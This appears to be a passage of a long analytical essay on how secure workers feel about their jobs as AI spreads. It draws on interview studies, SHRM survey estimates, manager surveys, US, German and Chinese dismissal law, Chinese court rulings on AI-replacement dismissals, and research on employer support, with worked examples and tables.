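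Six of the eight IT workers felt secure at present. They said that their role was vital, that employment law protected them, that their organisation supported them or that they were meeting expectations. The other two felt insecure because of the economy.

They gave different reasons when they thought about the future. Four did not fear being laid off, because they expected to provide "the brain" in a team of people and AI or were sure that AI would not take their jobs. Five thought that keeping a job would depend on continuing to learn. Three expected to become less secure as AI improved. The counts add up to more than eight because some people are in more than one group.

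What makes workers feel safe now may not protect them later. A programmer may be vital today because nobody else can maintain the billing system. Once AI can maintain it, she is no longer vital, even if she works as well as ever. Good performance might save her job if her employer must choose between her and a weaker colleague, but it won't help much if the employer closes the whole team.

Workers who expect to be "the brain" are predicting that AI will remain worse than people at some important part of the work. The IT workers who felt safe and those who didn't may have disagreed mainly about how good AI would become.

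Ghosh and colleagues let each person imagine their own AI, so the answers also depended on what they had in mind. Most of the IT workers imagined an assistant that would help with tasks like summarising meetings, planning schedules or suggesting code, and only one imagined AI that develops software. It is easy to expect to remain in charge of the thinking when the AI is only an assistant. Two years later, by METR's estimate, the best models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take an expert about 12 hours.

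All eight doctors felt their jobs were currently secure, largely because there are too few doctors. Four expected this to last, since doctors would still make the decisions and be responsible for patients. A fifth relied on a government contract. The other three expected to become less secure. One of them thought city hospitals with AI would need fewer doctors, leaving village practice as the only option.

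Responsibility for patients could protect a doctor's job even if AI became better at diagnosis, whereas a programmer who relies on having better judgement than AI would lose that advantage if AI's judgement surpassed theirs. But doctors are also protected by a shortage, which could disappear if AI lets each doctor treat twice as many patients, even if every patient still has a doctor responsible for them.

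These interviews can show what reasons people give, but not how common each reason is. Ghosh and colleagues recruited through social media and word of mouth, and nobody they interviewed was older than 46. Even if the eight IT workers had been a random sample, the share of all IT workers who expected to become less secure could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues also write in their discussion that participants did not see AI as a threat to their job security, but nine of the 24 expected to become less secure or to lose their jobs.

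*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) found a similar mixture of confidence and concern in a larger sample of 204 software professionals in 38 countries. The researchers surveyed them between May and November 2025, recruiting mainly through their own contacts. Of the respondents, 79 per cent expected AI to redefine their role within five years rather than replace it, and 21 per cent expected to be replaced. But 54 per cent expected fewer software jobs, so at least 33 per cent (54 − 21) expected the number of jobs to fall without expecting to be replaced themselves.

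### How SHRM estimates that 5 per cent of jobs are at high risk

SHRM's April 2026 survey of 14,245 American workers shows how many think something other than technology protects their job. In the table, "computing" means computer and mathematical occupations.

| Share of jobs | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Computing, 2025 | Computing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half automated | 15.1% | 20% | 32% | 51.2% |
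| At least one nontechnical barrier | 63.3% | 60.4% | 62.3% | 78.2% |
| At least half automated, with no barrier | 6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | At least 7.9% |

SHRM counts the jobs in the last row as at high risk of displacement. The 5.1 per cent is about 7.9 million jobs.

Workers report what share of their tasks is automated and whether their job has a barrier. SHRM uses these answers to estimate the share of high-risk jobs in each of 830 occupations. Because each occupation has only about 17 respondents on average, SHRM also uses answers from people in similar occupations, giving more weight to the most similar ones. It gives less weight to people who report extreme levels of automation or AI use for their kind of work.

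Suppose 20 auditors respond and two of them are at high risk. Another 80 people in similar occupations respond, four of them at high risk, and each counts half as much as an auditor. The estimate for auditors is then:

(2 + ½ × 4) ÷ (20 + ½ × 80) = 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 6.7%

If the country has 100,000 auditors, about 6,700 of their jobs are at high risk. SHRM adds up the results for all occupations to get its national figure.

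Automation spread between 2025 and 2026, but the share of jobs at high risk fell. The published figures explain this fall. Dividing the last row of the table by the first gives the share of half-automated jobs that have no barrier. The other jobs without barriers must be less automated.

| Jobs with no barrier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Among jobs at least half automated | 40% | 26% |
| Among all other jobs | 36% | 43% |

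Workers in highly automated jobs were slightly less likely than others to report a barrier in 2025, but much more likely to in 2026. If 40 per cent of half-automated jobs had still lacked a barrier in 2026, the share of jobs at high risk would have risen to about 8 per cent, or more than 12 million jobs. The apparent improvement depends entirely on more of these workers reporting that something protects them.

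### Real barriers, or beliefs about them?

In 2025, SHRM asked workers whether "real-world barriers" would still prevent their job from being automated if a technology could do all of it autonomously. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical situation. A programmer may be sure her managers would never replace her, but they might disagree.

The measure also treats every barrier as complete protection, so a pilot whom the law requires in the cockpit counts the same as a receptionist whose employer thinks some guests like to see a person. But SHRM counted workers who answered "Don't know" as having no barrier, which overstates the risk if some of them are protected.

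More importantly, the question is about whether a job can disappear completely. Suppose an employer could cut a team of ten analysts to five but would always need someone to present the results to clients. All ten could truthfully report a barrier, and SHRM would count none of them as at high risk, although half could lose their jobs.

The change in computing suggests that beliefs about barriers changed more than the barriers did. The share of computing jobs with a barrier rose by 16 percentage points in a year, from slightly below the national average to the highest of any occupational group. New laws or changes in customers' tastes seem unlikely to have created barriers for another one in six computing jobs that quickly.

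SHRM's labour economist, Justin Ladner, suggests that people who use AI regularly understand its limits better and notice which parts of their jobs are hard to replace. This is plausible, since a programmer who has spent a year correcting AI's code may have learned that her employer won't release it without a human check. But people whose work is most automated also have the most to gain from believing that something protects them, as in Goethals and Ziegelmayer's account of workers defending themselves against anxiety. Under either explanation, reported barriers would rise with automation, so which one is right can't be determined from the survey.

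Workers' reports of automation also partly reflect perception. SHRM acknowledges that people may have become more aware of existing automation, which would explain some of the rise from 15.1 to 20 per cent. "Automation" also includes older software, such as a payroll system that calculates deductions. Workers distinguish it from AI use, and 43 per cent of respondents said they used AI for a larger share of their tasks than was automated.

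The 5.1 per cent is therefore best read as the share of jobs that their holders describe as mostly automated and unprotected. The share that employers could eliminate could be very different.

### Clients who prefer a person

Clients' preference for a human is the barrier that workers report most often, but it became less common in 2026. Among jobs with at least one barrier, the share with this one fell from 73.6 to 62.7 per cent. The share of jobs with at least one barrier also fell, from 63.3 to 60.4 per cent, so the share of all jobs with this barrier fell from about 47 to 38 per cent.

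Part of the fall may come from a change in the survey. In 2026 SHRM added the employer's own policies and decisions to the list of possible barriers. Respondents could choose several barriers, but some who had chosen client preference in 2025 as the closest answer may have chosen only the new option in 2026. Computing jobs also make up a larger share of the jobs with barriers than in 2025, and many programmers rarely meet a client.

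SHRM suggests that clients are getting used to AI as it improves, and that workers have noticed. Ladner (2025) had warned in *Reality Check* that more jobs would become exposed as customers grew more comfortable with AI. Customer preferences can also favor human workers. Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, resumed hiring people for customer service after its attempt to automate almost all of the work was poorly received.

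How much a client's preference for a human protects a worker depends on how much extra the client will pay. Suppose someone would pay up to £200 extra to have a human accountant do her tax return. If the accountant charges £1,000 and an AI service charges £900, she stays with the accountant. If the AI service cuts its price to £100, she leaves, even though her preference for a human hasn't changed.

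Clients' preference for dealing with a person mainly protects the workers they deal with. An accountancy firm's client may insist on meeting a partner but not know whether trainees or an AI system prepared the accounts.

### Job postings fell more where SHRM's risk is higher

SHRM compared its risk estimates with employers' job postings. It divided 755 occupations into four groups by the share of their jobs at high risk, and tracked twelve-month average postings in each group from November 2022 to April 2026. Postings fell by about 25 per cent in the two lower-risk groups and by around 40 per cent in the two higher-risk groups. If postings for a typical higher-risk occupation had fallen by the same percentage as those for the lower-risk ones, it would have had about a quarter more postings by April 2026 (0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25).

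We would expect this if employers were automating the work and hiring fewer people to do it. However, SHRM warns that its highest-risk occupations are concentrated in particular industries, so the technology industry's cutbacks after its pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap.

Another problem is that SHRM measured risk in April 2026, at the end of the period, so the measure did not predict the fall in postings. The fall may even have affected the measure, since a designer who has seen her employer stop hiring designers may be less inclined to believe that anything protects her job. It would be more informative to rank occupations by their risk in the 2025 survey and see what happened to postings afterwards.

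Even that comparison would not show whether barriers protect anyone, because SHRM's ranking combines barriers with automation. The higher-risk occupations could have lost more postings only because they are more automated. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare equally automated occupations that differ in the share of workers reporting barriers. If postings fell just as much where barriers were common as where they were rare, the barriers would not be protecting new hires, though they might still protect people already in the job.

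### "Someone has to be accountable"

An IT worker interviewed by Ghosh and colleagues argued that "the law cannot get hold of AI, someone has to be accountable." The worker was explaining why humans would continue to make the critical decisions, but this is also one of the best arguments for job security. Unlike an argument based on human skill, it still holds if AI does the work better. A client who loses money on a faulty contract needs a person or a company to sue, however well AI can write contracts.

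Other software developers expect accountability to keep people involved. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), several developers said that humans would still have to review AI-written code, and one said this would help the organisation avoid lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit is a reason to have someone check the code, but it doesn't determine who checks it or how many people are needed.

Suppose ten programmers each work 40 hours a week, 30 writing code and 10 checking each other's. AI then takes over all the writing, and the programmers only check code.

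| What the employer does | Hours of checking a week | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps output the same and checks it as before | 100 | 3 |
| Keeps output the same, but AI's code takes twice as long to check | 200 | 5 |
| Doubles output, and AI's code takes twice as long to check | 400 | 10 |
| Keeps output the same and checks one piece in five | 20 | 1 |

In every row a human is accountable for the code, but the number of jobs ranges from one to ten. The number depends on how much software the employer can sell, how long checking takes and how much of the work gets checked.

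Ladner gives airline pilots as an example of people who keep their jobs although automation does most of the work. Modern airliners fly with very little input from pilots, but the law requires pilots and many passengers would refuse to board without one. Crews can still shrink while someone remains in charge, however. Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, until automated systems took over the engineer's work.

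Checking AI output currently takes a lot of time. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, about a quarter of the AI users who described their difficulties mentioned reviewing and validating its output. This creates work for experienced people, but it is a weak basis for long-term security because employers have a strong incentive to buy AI that makes fewer mistakes or is easier to check.

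Employers may also decide that some work needs little checking. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of software architects considered accountability a human responsibility but thought the amount of human oversight should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how much it would cost to change later. By that standard, a programmer who designs a bank's payment system has more reason to expect to be needed than one who adjusts the layout of its website.

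The architects left open who should be accountable when AI-managed systems become too large for one person to oversee. An employer could hire more people to share the work, or leave one person answerable for far more than she can check, which would protect her job only until something went wrong.

### Managers want human checks but expect to hire less

Managers' plans are a better guide to how many people employers think they need. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. The firms were in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software companies, media agencies and tax consultancies. Each manager was asked to imagine a lasting need for more entry-level work. A randomly chosen half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the rest about tasks that required judgement,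 such as preparing individual recommendations.

Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when tasks required judgement (an average of 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5) than when tasks were standardised (3.2). This supports workers' expectation that their judgement will protect them, at least compared with colleagues who do routine work. The managers also thought it very important for a human to review AI's output, rating this 4.3 out of 5 on average even for standardised tasks.

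The managers' answers pointed toward hiring fewer experienced staff, contrary to what Rost and Stephany predicted before the survey. If all that reviewing required more experienced staff, managers should expect to hire more of them.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring over two years | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31% | 25% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 6% | 10% |

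Many of these managers presumably think their current staff can do the checking. They can want a human to review everything AI produces and still want to hire fewer people.

But most managers expected no effect, and the survey counted firms rather than jobs. The few firms that planned to hire more could outweigh a larger number making small cuts if they took on many people. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected it to keep falling, 42 per cent thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 29 per cent of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Some struggling firms may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway, or they may be keener to use AI to save money.

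A fall in entry-level hiring could benefit experienced staff at these firms. The architects' focus group worried about how juniors would become seniors if AI replaced mentoring. If too few juniors advance, people who can check AI's work will become scarce, and those who already have the experience may be more secure than they are today.

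## Expecting security from employment law

The IT workers who told Ghosh and colleagues that employment law protected them were describing a different protection from the legal barrier in SHRM's survey. SHRM asked about laws that prevent an employer from fully automating a job. Employment law mostly limits when and how an employer may dismiss someone, whether or not the work still needs a person. A worker can have either protection without the other.

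### Protecting a task or protecting a worker

Some laws require a human to do or approve particular work. In many countries only a licensed auditor may sign a company's audit, and German law reserves most tax advice for tax advisers, lawyers and auditors. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, once those rules take effect.

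These rules protect only as many jobs as the task needs. The table shows how each kind of law would affect an accountancy firm with ten licensed auditors and ten unlicensed analysts.

| What the firm wants to do | Law requiring a human auditor | Law limiting dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all ten auditors with AI | Forbids it | Restricts the dismissals |
| Keep two auditors to check and sign, and dismiss eight | Allows it, if two can do the checking properly | Restricts the dismissals |
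| Replace the ten analysts with AI | Does not apply | Restricts the dismissals |
| Keep everyone but hire nobody new | Allows it | Allows it |

Limits on dismissal help only people who already have a job, whereas a law requiring a human auditor also helps people who have not yet joined the profession, because firms will need new auditors when the current ones retire.

### Replacing ten analysts in three countries

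Suppose a firm has 120 employees in one office, including 15 market analysts. It has bought AI that can do the work of ten analysts, and it wants to dismiss ten of the analysts.

Most employment in the United States is "at will", so an employer can usually dismiss a worker at any time, even the same day, without giving a reason. It may not choose whom to dismiss by race, sex or age, for example, and a union agreement or individual contract can add protection. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal.

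The main federal law on mass layoffs, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, doesn't restrict an employer's reasons for them either. It requires at least 60 days' notice of large layoffs, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that the law covers employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-time staff. A layoff counts if at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the staff there. Closing a site, or a whole operating unit within it, counts if at least 50 people lose their jobs.

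Dismissing ten analysts falls far short of the number that requires notice under the Act. Job losses at different sites are counted separately, so a company with ten offices could dismiss 49 people in each, 490 in all, without giving notice.

Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act requires a valid reason to dismiss anyone who has worked for more than six months in a business with more than ten employees. Urgent operational reasons are valid, and a decision to have AI or other software do the work can qualify. Labour courts check that the employer has really made that decision, that the work has really gone, and that the firm has no suitable vacancy for the person, but they don't normally judge whether the decision was wise.

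The firm must then decide which 10 of its 15 analysts to dismiss. Under the rules on social selection, it must weigh length of service, age, dependants and severe disability when choosing between people who could do each other's jobs. It can exempt someone whose skills it particularly needs. Unless the firm exempts her, a childless analyst of 28 who joined two years ago will probably lose her job before a 50-year-old colleague with three children, even if she is better at working with AI.

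If the staff have elected a works council, the firm must consult it before every dismissal; otherwise the dismissal is void. The council can object to a dismissal but cannot veto it. In larger cuts or major reorganisations, it can also negotiate over how the firm carries out the change and what it pays those who leave.

The *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* also requires employers to have a reason for dismissing someone. Article 40 lets them dismiss an employee if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one. In the cases published in 2025 and 2026, arbitrators and judges decided that replacement by AI was not such a change.

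| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is replacement by AI a valid reason? | The employer needs no reason | Yes, if the work has gone and there is no suitable vacancy | Not under Article 40, according to the published cases |
| Minimum notice for these ten analysts | None under federal law | Four weeks to seven months, depending on length of service | 30 days, or a month's pay instead |
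| Severance pay | None required | No general right, though many workers negotiate it | A month's pay per year of service, doubled if the dismissal is unlawful |

Chinese law could be more favourable to the firm if it were slightly smaller. Article 41 has separate rules for layoffs of at least 20 people or 10 per cent of the staff, and it lists major technological innovation as one of the grounds. The ten analysts are 8 per cent of the firm's 120 staff, but would reach the 10 per cent threshold if it had 100. A firm of that size could try to use Article 41 if it first tried to change the analysts' contracts, consulted the union or staff, and reported its plan to the labour authorities. It is unclear from the published cases whether buying an AI system would count as major technological innovation.

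### Three Chinese cases

The Beijing authorities published the earliest of these cases in December 2025. A man named Liu had collected map data by hand since July 2009, according to Caixin Global (2026). His company switched to AI-led automated collection and closed his department in early 2024, and dismissed him at the end of that year.

The Chinese news site 环球网 describes the arbitration panel's reasoning in *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025). Under guidance for Beijing's courts and arbitrators, a major change must be something the two sides could not have foreseen when they signed the contract, typically a natural disaster or a change in the law that forces a company to move or stop production. The panel decided that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, and that dismissing Liu passed an ordinary business risk on to him. The company then took the dispute to court,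 according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

Almost any commercial decision is a response to competition. If a company could claim the exception by arguing that it had no real choice because competitors using AI would have undercut it, the exception would cover most dismissals and the rule would have little effect.

The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of Zhou, a quality assurance supervisor who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month until AI took over his tasks. His company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan, a 40 per cent pay cut, and dismissed him when he refused. Zhou won in arbitration, in the district court and on appeal.

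The appeal court found that AI replacement was not a major change, that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform, and that the pay cut made its offer of another job unreasonable. It is unclear whether a better offer would have changed the outcome, though if AI replacement is not a major change, Article 40 would not justify the dismissal even if Zhou had refused a reasonable offer.

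The court also noted that the company was not downsizing or in financial difficulty, according to Fortune (2026). A struggling employer might therefore justify the same dismissal more easily than a profitable early adopter of AI.

In June 2026 a Guangzhou court published the case of Wei, a graphic designer whose work AI had taken over after more than three years. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that his company paid him 41,000 yuan in severance and that the court ordered it to pay another 35,000 yuan (about $5,200). The judge said employers should offer affected staff other positions or training before ending their contracts.

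None of the three accounts mentions the worker getting his job back. Chinese law lets an unlawfully dismissed worker ask for reinstatement, but he receives compensation instead if the contract can no longer continue, which is likely when his whole department is gone.

For an employer, the rulings may therefore work more like a fee for dismissing people than a ban on it. Ignoring the cap for high earners, an analyst with four years' service who earns 25,000 yuan a month would be owed 100,000 yuan in severance after a lawful dismissal and 200,000 after an unlawful one. If AI does her work for almost nothing, the employer saves the extra 100,000 yuan in four months by no longer paying her salary. For someone like Liu, with 15 years of service, the difference would be at least 15 months' pay.

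Courts elsewhere in China don't have to follow these decisions, but Zhou's lawyer told The Star that the Hangzhou court had designated its ruling as one that other courts can follow (*Fired over AI, vindicated by court*, 2026). The lawyer also said workers had become far more willing to sue. Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Michigan Public that Chinese law is to some extent more protective than German or American law. But Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, said the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce it rigorously.

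The national government has not turned the rulings into a general ban. In October 2026 the General Office of China's State Council issued 18-item guidance that encourages companies to experiment with an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move to other jobs. The guidance also tells officials to assess the risk to employment when they review certain AI projects, and to be careful about the pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries, which are unlikely to include an office of analysts.

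### How jobs disappear without a dismissal

The firm with 15 analysts could shrink its team without dismissing anyone by not replacing those who leave. If a fifth of them leave each year, about five will remain after five years (15 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 4.9). None of the three legal systems generally obliges a private employer to fill a vacancy. Strict limits on dismissal may make this approach more attractive, because they make dismissal more expensive. The law would then protect the present analysts but leave fewer openings for graduates looking for a first job.

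Fixed-term contracts give employers a quicker way to cut staff. A German employer can usually hire a new employee for up to two years without needing a special reason for the time limit. When the contract runs out, the job ends without a dismissal, so the employer needs no operational reason and social selection doesn't apply. Chinese fixed-term contracts can also expire, although the employer usually owes severance unless the worker turns down a renewal on terms at least as good. A Chinese worker who has completed two fixed-term contracts in a row can generally ask for a permanent one, so an employer that expects AI to improve has a reason to let workers go before they qualify.

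Employers can also persuade people to leave. New York's law on layoff notices excludes voluntary departures and retirements from its definition of employment loss, so a bank that pays 30 analysts to resign may never have to announce a layoff. In Germany and China, a worker who signs a termination agreement usually gives up the chance to challenge a dismissal. She may still be better off if the payment is large, but she has to decide before she knows how hard it will be to find another job.

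Work can also move to another country or company. German courts generally accept outsourcing as a business decision, so a firm could close its analysis department and buy reports from a supplier that produces them with AI. The firm could then truthfully say that it no longer has work for its analysts, and the supplier using AI would not be the company that dismissed them.

An analyst may also work for a consultancy whose clients start using AI to do their own research. The consultancy loses half its income and has to cut staff, though it hasn't replaced anyone with AI. In all three countries, lost income would be a much more conventional reason for layoffs than replacing staff with AI. Rulings like those in Beijing and Hangzhou would do little to protect her, because they concern employers that chose to adopt AI, and here the clients did.

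Recent hires are among the least protected employees. In Germany, they may not have worked the six months required for protection against dismissal, and those who have will often rank low for protection in social selection. In China, an unlawful dismissal after one year costs the employer only one extra month's pay. Under the WARN Act, employees who have worked for the employer for less than six of the past 12 months count as "part-time", even if they work full-time, according to the text published by Justia. They don't count towards the 50 job losses that trigger the duty to give notice.

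Staff in very small German firms have little protection at any age, and freelancers in all three countries mostly fall outside dismissal law. A translation agency can stop sending work to a freelance translator without giving notice, paying severance or explaining that it now uses AI.

### Stricter protection, less secure workers

*Job security and job protection* (Clark and Postel-Vinay, 2009) reports that workers felt less secure in European countries with stricter job protection and more secure in those with more generous unemployment benefits. Both patterns held for permanent and temporary jobs in the private sector, but not for permanent public sector jobs, where workers felt most secure.

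In a 2004 draft, Clark and Postel-Vinay followed 12,091 men in 12 countries who rated their satisfaction with their job security from 1 to 6 each year from 1997 to 2001. They compared these ratings with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's scores for how strict each country's job protection was and how much of a worker's pay unemployment benefits replaced.

Anxious people may seek out safe jobs, which would make those jobs look less reassuring than they are. To account for this, Clark and Postel-Vinay used each man's answers and job changes over the five years to sort the sample into eight groups that differed in their attitudes to security and patterns of employment. After this adjustment, permanent public jobs stood out more clearly as the most secure and temporary jobs as the least, and the link between strict protection and insecurity remained.

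One explanation is that strict protection makes job loss rarer but more harmful. Employers who find it hard to dismiss people are also more cautious about hiring, so workers who lose their jobs stay unemployed longer. Satisfaction with job security probably reflects both the chance of losing a job and the harm it would do. The invented figures below show how a worker could be less likely to lose his job but still have more to fear.

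| | Light protection, generous benefits | Strict protection, low benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the job this year | 10% | 6% |
| Time unemployed after losing it | 4 months | 10 months |
| Expected time unemployed | 0.4 months | 0.6 months |
| Share of pay that benefits replace | 80% | 50% |
| Expected loss of pay | 0.08 months' pay | 0.30 months' pay |

If researchers asked only about the chance of losing the job, the worker with strict protection would seem more secure. Clark and Postel-Vinay acknowledge that a question about probability would also have been useful, but they knew of no survey that asked one in enough countries.

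Insecurity could also lead to strict laws, since worried voters may demand them. The study includes thousands of men but only 12 countries' laws. Workers felt least secure mainly in southern Europe, which differs from Denmark or the Netherlands in many other ways. Clark and Postel-Vinay adjusted for regional unemployment, but they could not rule out every other explanation with so few countries. In earlier research, Böckerman found the same pattern in 16 countries, while a 1997 OECD study found no link between job protection and insecurity.

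A change in French law provides better evidence of cause and effect, at least for workers whom a law leaves unprotected. In 1999 France raised a tax that large private firms paid when they laid off people over 50. Clark and Lepinteur found that the increase made younger employees of those firms less secure, presumably because they had become relatively cheap to dismiss, and less likely to have another child. German social selection could similarly affect a young analyst who knows that her older colleagues are better protected.

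These studies predate modern AI, which could make jobs scarce across a whole occupation. Unemployment benefits may then come to matter more to analysts than limits on dismissal, which don't help people find new work.

The Chinese cases offer only anecdotes about how workers feel. Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who became frightened during an internship at an AI company, told Michigan Public that legal protection was necessary, but she still worried about competing for a limited number of jobs. Zhou won his case, but his lawyer said he had "acute professional anxiety" about his future career. He is middle-aged, has a family to support, and is looking for work in an industry that prefers younger people.

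## Expecting security from the employer's support

Some of the IT workers Ghosh and colleagues interviewed felt secure because their organisation supported them. Unlike legal protection, this support usually cannot be enforced if the employer withdraws it.

Perceived organisational support is a general impression that workers form from many experiences, above all with their own manager. Kurtessis, Eisenberger and colleagues (2015), in *Perceived Organizational Support*, combined 558 studies and found that feeling supported by a supervisor correlated at 0.60 with feeling supported by the organisation, and support from co-workers at 0.47. According to the theory they tested, good treatment makes workers feel more supported when the employer chose it freely than when the law or a shortage of staff forced it. An American analyst whose employer could dismiss her today but keeps her on may therefore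 feel more supported than a German analyst protected by law, even if the German's job is safer.

Employer support could reduce fear of AI by giving workers information. If a manager explains which tasks the company plans to automate, workers don't have to rely on rumours, although this will only calm them if the plans are reassuring. Retraining can also suggest that workers' jobs are safe, since an employer has little reason to train people it expects to dismiss. Good severance pay or help with finding another job should reduce a worker's worry by making displacement easier to bear, but it should not change how likely she thinks displacement is.

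### Frequent AI users who feel respected are less afraid

Makridis used four waves of Gallup's surveys of employed Americans, from 2023 to early 2026, in which many people took part more than once. Frequent AI users, those who used it at least several times a week, more often thought displacement within five years was very likely than people who used AI a few times a month or year. The gap was largest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

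Workers who strongly agreed that they felt respected at work, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were about six or seven points less likely to expect displacement. The link between frequent AI use and fear was also 6.8 points smaller for workers who felt most respected. The invented figures below illustrate that difference.

| Share who expect displacement | Feel less respected | Feel most respected |
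|---|---|---|
| Occasional AI users | 15% | 15% |
| Frequent AI users | 25% | 18.2% |
| Difference | 10 points | 3.2 points |

For workers who felt most strongly that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, the link was 11.1 points smaller. Makridis's working paper on the same surveys, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (2026), puts this reduction at up to 9.0 points, so its size seems to depend on the method. In its most heavily adjusted analysis of respect, the working paper also estimates that frequent use adds 6 points to the share of workers who expect displacement. If the 6.8-point reduction comes from the same analysis, frequent users who feel most respected are no more likely to expect displacement than occasional users.

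Makridis describes the 6.8-point reduction as a large share of the 19 per cent of all workers who expect displacement. But it applies only to frequent users, who made up about 27 per cent of workers in early 2026 (Makridis, 2026, *The Organizational Transmission of AI*). Among infrequent users, good management made little difference to fear of displacement. If it made none, giving every frequent user the best management would lower the share of all workers who expect displacement by at most 2 to 3 points (0.27 × 6.8 ≈ 1.8 and 0.27 × 11.1 ≈ 3.0).

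That is at most half of the six- or seven-point gap between workers who feel supported and those who don't. The gap comes from comparing different people, while the smaller estimate comes from changes in the same person's answers. Much of the gap may therefore reflect lasting differences between the workers or their jobs. Cheerful people, for example, may rate both their employer and their prospects highly.

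Makridis also tracked what happened when the same person went from not expecting displacement to considering it at least somewhat likely.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Engagement with work | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

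If engagement follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the workforce to about the 42nd percentile. This is a modest change for one person, but it could matter to an employer if it happened to hundreds of staff.

Fear may not be the cause, because a programmer who is exhausted after a bad project may temporarily take a darker view of everything, including AI. Comparing workers with themselves over time only removes the effect of a gloomy personality.

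### Are supported workers safer, or only calmer?

These results don't show that workers who feel supported keep their jobs more often. Two analysts with the same exposure score may differ in how much they fear losing their jobs because one has a kinder manager, or because one works for a growing company. Profitable companies can more easily afford both considerate management and a full staff.

Following the same worker over time only partly solves this problem, because her employer's circumstances can change too. Suppose a consultancy wins a large contract. Its managers have more time and money for their staff, and it needs all its analysts. An analyst there may tell Gallup that she feels more respected and less afraid of losing her job than last year, but the contract caused both changes.

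Fear of losing their jobs may also make people feel less supported. Kurtessis and colleagues list job security among the conditions that lead workers to feel their organisation values them. An accountant who hears that her department may close could reasonably conclude that her employer doesn't care about her, even if her manager is as kind as before.

If researchers also recorded who later lost their jobs, Gallup's data could help show whether support from an employer makes workers safer. Makridis analysed only employed people, so the results would leave out a worker who felt supported, lost her job and didn't find another. A better test would compare people who do the same work for the same company but rate their managers differently. If those who felt supported lost their jobs as often as the others, support would have reduced their worry but not their risk. It might also leave them less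 prepared, since people who don't expect displacement are less likely to be looking for another job.

Clear communication about AI could similarly raise or lower workers' fear. Makridis reports that the share of workers who strongly agree that their employer has communicated a clear AI strategy rose from 15 per cent in 2024 to 26 per cent. Workers who saw a clear strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. Frequent users are generally more afraid, so an employer's guidance could increase fear by encouraging people to use AI, while also making each user less afraid.

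Among people who changed employers, frequent AI use without a clear strategy from their employer was associated with burnout 0.27 standard deviations higher, and a clear strategy offset 0.23 of that difference. But workers could also regard a plan to halve their department as a clear strategy. Useful feedback from managers was the strongest predictor of whether workers saw a clear strategy, so some of the strategy's apparent benefit may come from having a good manager.

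### Support and the wish to leave

Psychologists have studied employer support more often as a protection against stress and resignation than as a predictor of job loss. Matias and Carneiro Pinto (2026), in *The rise of AI in the workplace*, surveyed 106 Portuguese professionals whose organisations had adopted AI. Respondents rated their fear of AI, their employer's support and their job security from 1 to 5. Among those who felt little support, each extra point of fear was associated with 0.58 points less job security. Among those who felt well supported, the drop was 0.38 points, about a third smaller.

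Some of that difference may come from the scale. The average rating for job security was 4.2 out of 5, and the most common was 5. If people with supportive employers gave ratings close to the maximum, their answers had less room to vary with fear. A strong link between fear and job security is also to be expected because the questions overlapped. One item on fear was about AI replacing people in the respondent's industry, and one on job security was about having to leave a job because of AI.

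Employer support did not weaken the link between fear of AI and career dissatisfaction. A supportive employer may convince a translator that she will keep her job this year without convincing her that translation has a future. In written answers, several people complained about a lack of information. One had heard rumours about AI but said that "no one really explains how it will affect our jobs."

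The research on quitting comes largely from hotels. *Hotel employee's artificial intelligence and robotics awareness* (Li, Bonn and Ye, 2019) studied whether support and competition between colleagues change the link between awareness of AI and robots and the intention to leave. "Awareness" means a worker's belief about how the technology will affect their career. *Employee Well-being in the Age of AI* (Sadeghi, 2024), a review of this literature, reports that greater awareness was associated with a stronger intention to quit, especially in competitive workplaces, and that support helped with workers' concerns.

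In *The effect of STARA awareness on hotel employees' turnover intention*, Başer, Büyükbeşe and Ivanov surveyed 324 Turkish hotel workers on the premise that workers' view of technology could affect how supported they feel. Awareness of the technology damaged workers' relationship with their employer, although those who saw it as an aid to their careers were more engaged. Başer and colleagues also warn that depressed employees may not recognise the value their organisation places on them. The same support from an employer could therefore reassure some workers but not others.

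These studies offer little evidence about whether an accountant will be displaced. A hotel worker who intends to quit may never do so, and quitting is a job separation but not a displacement. But the studies suggest that employer support can affect who stays long enough to find out whether their fears were justified.

### Training people to use AI doesn't promise them a job

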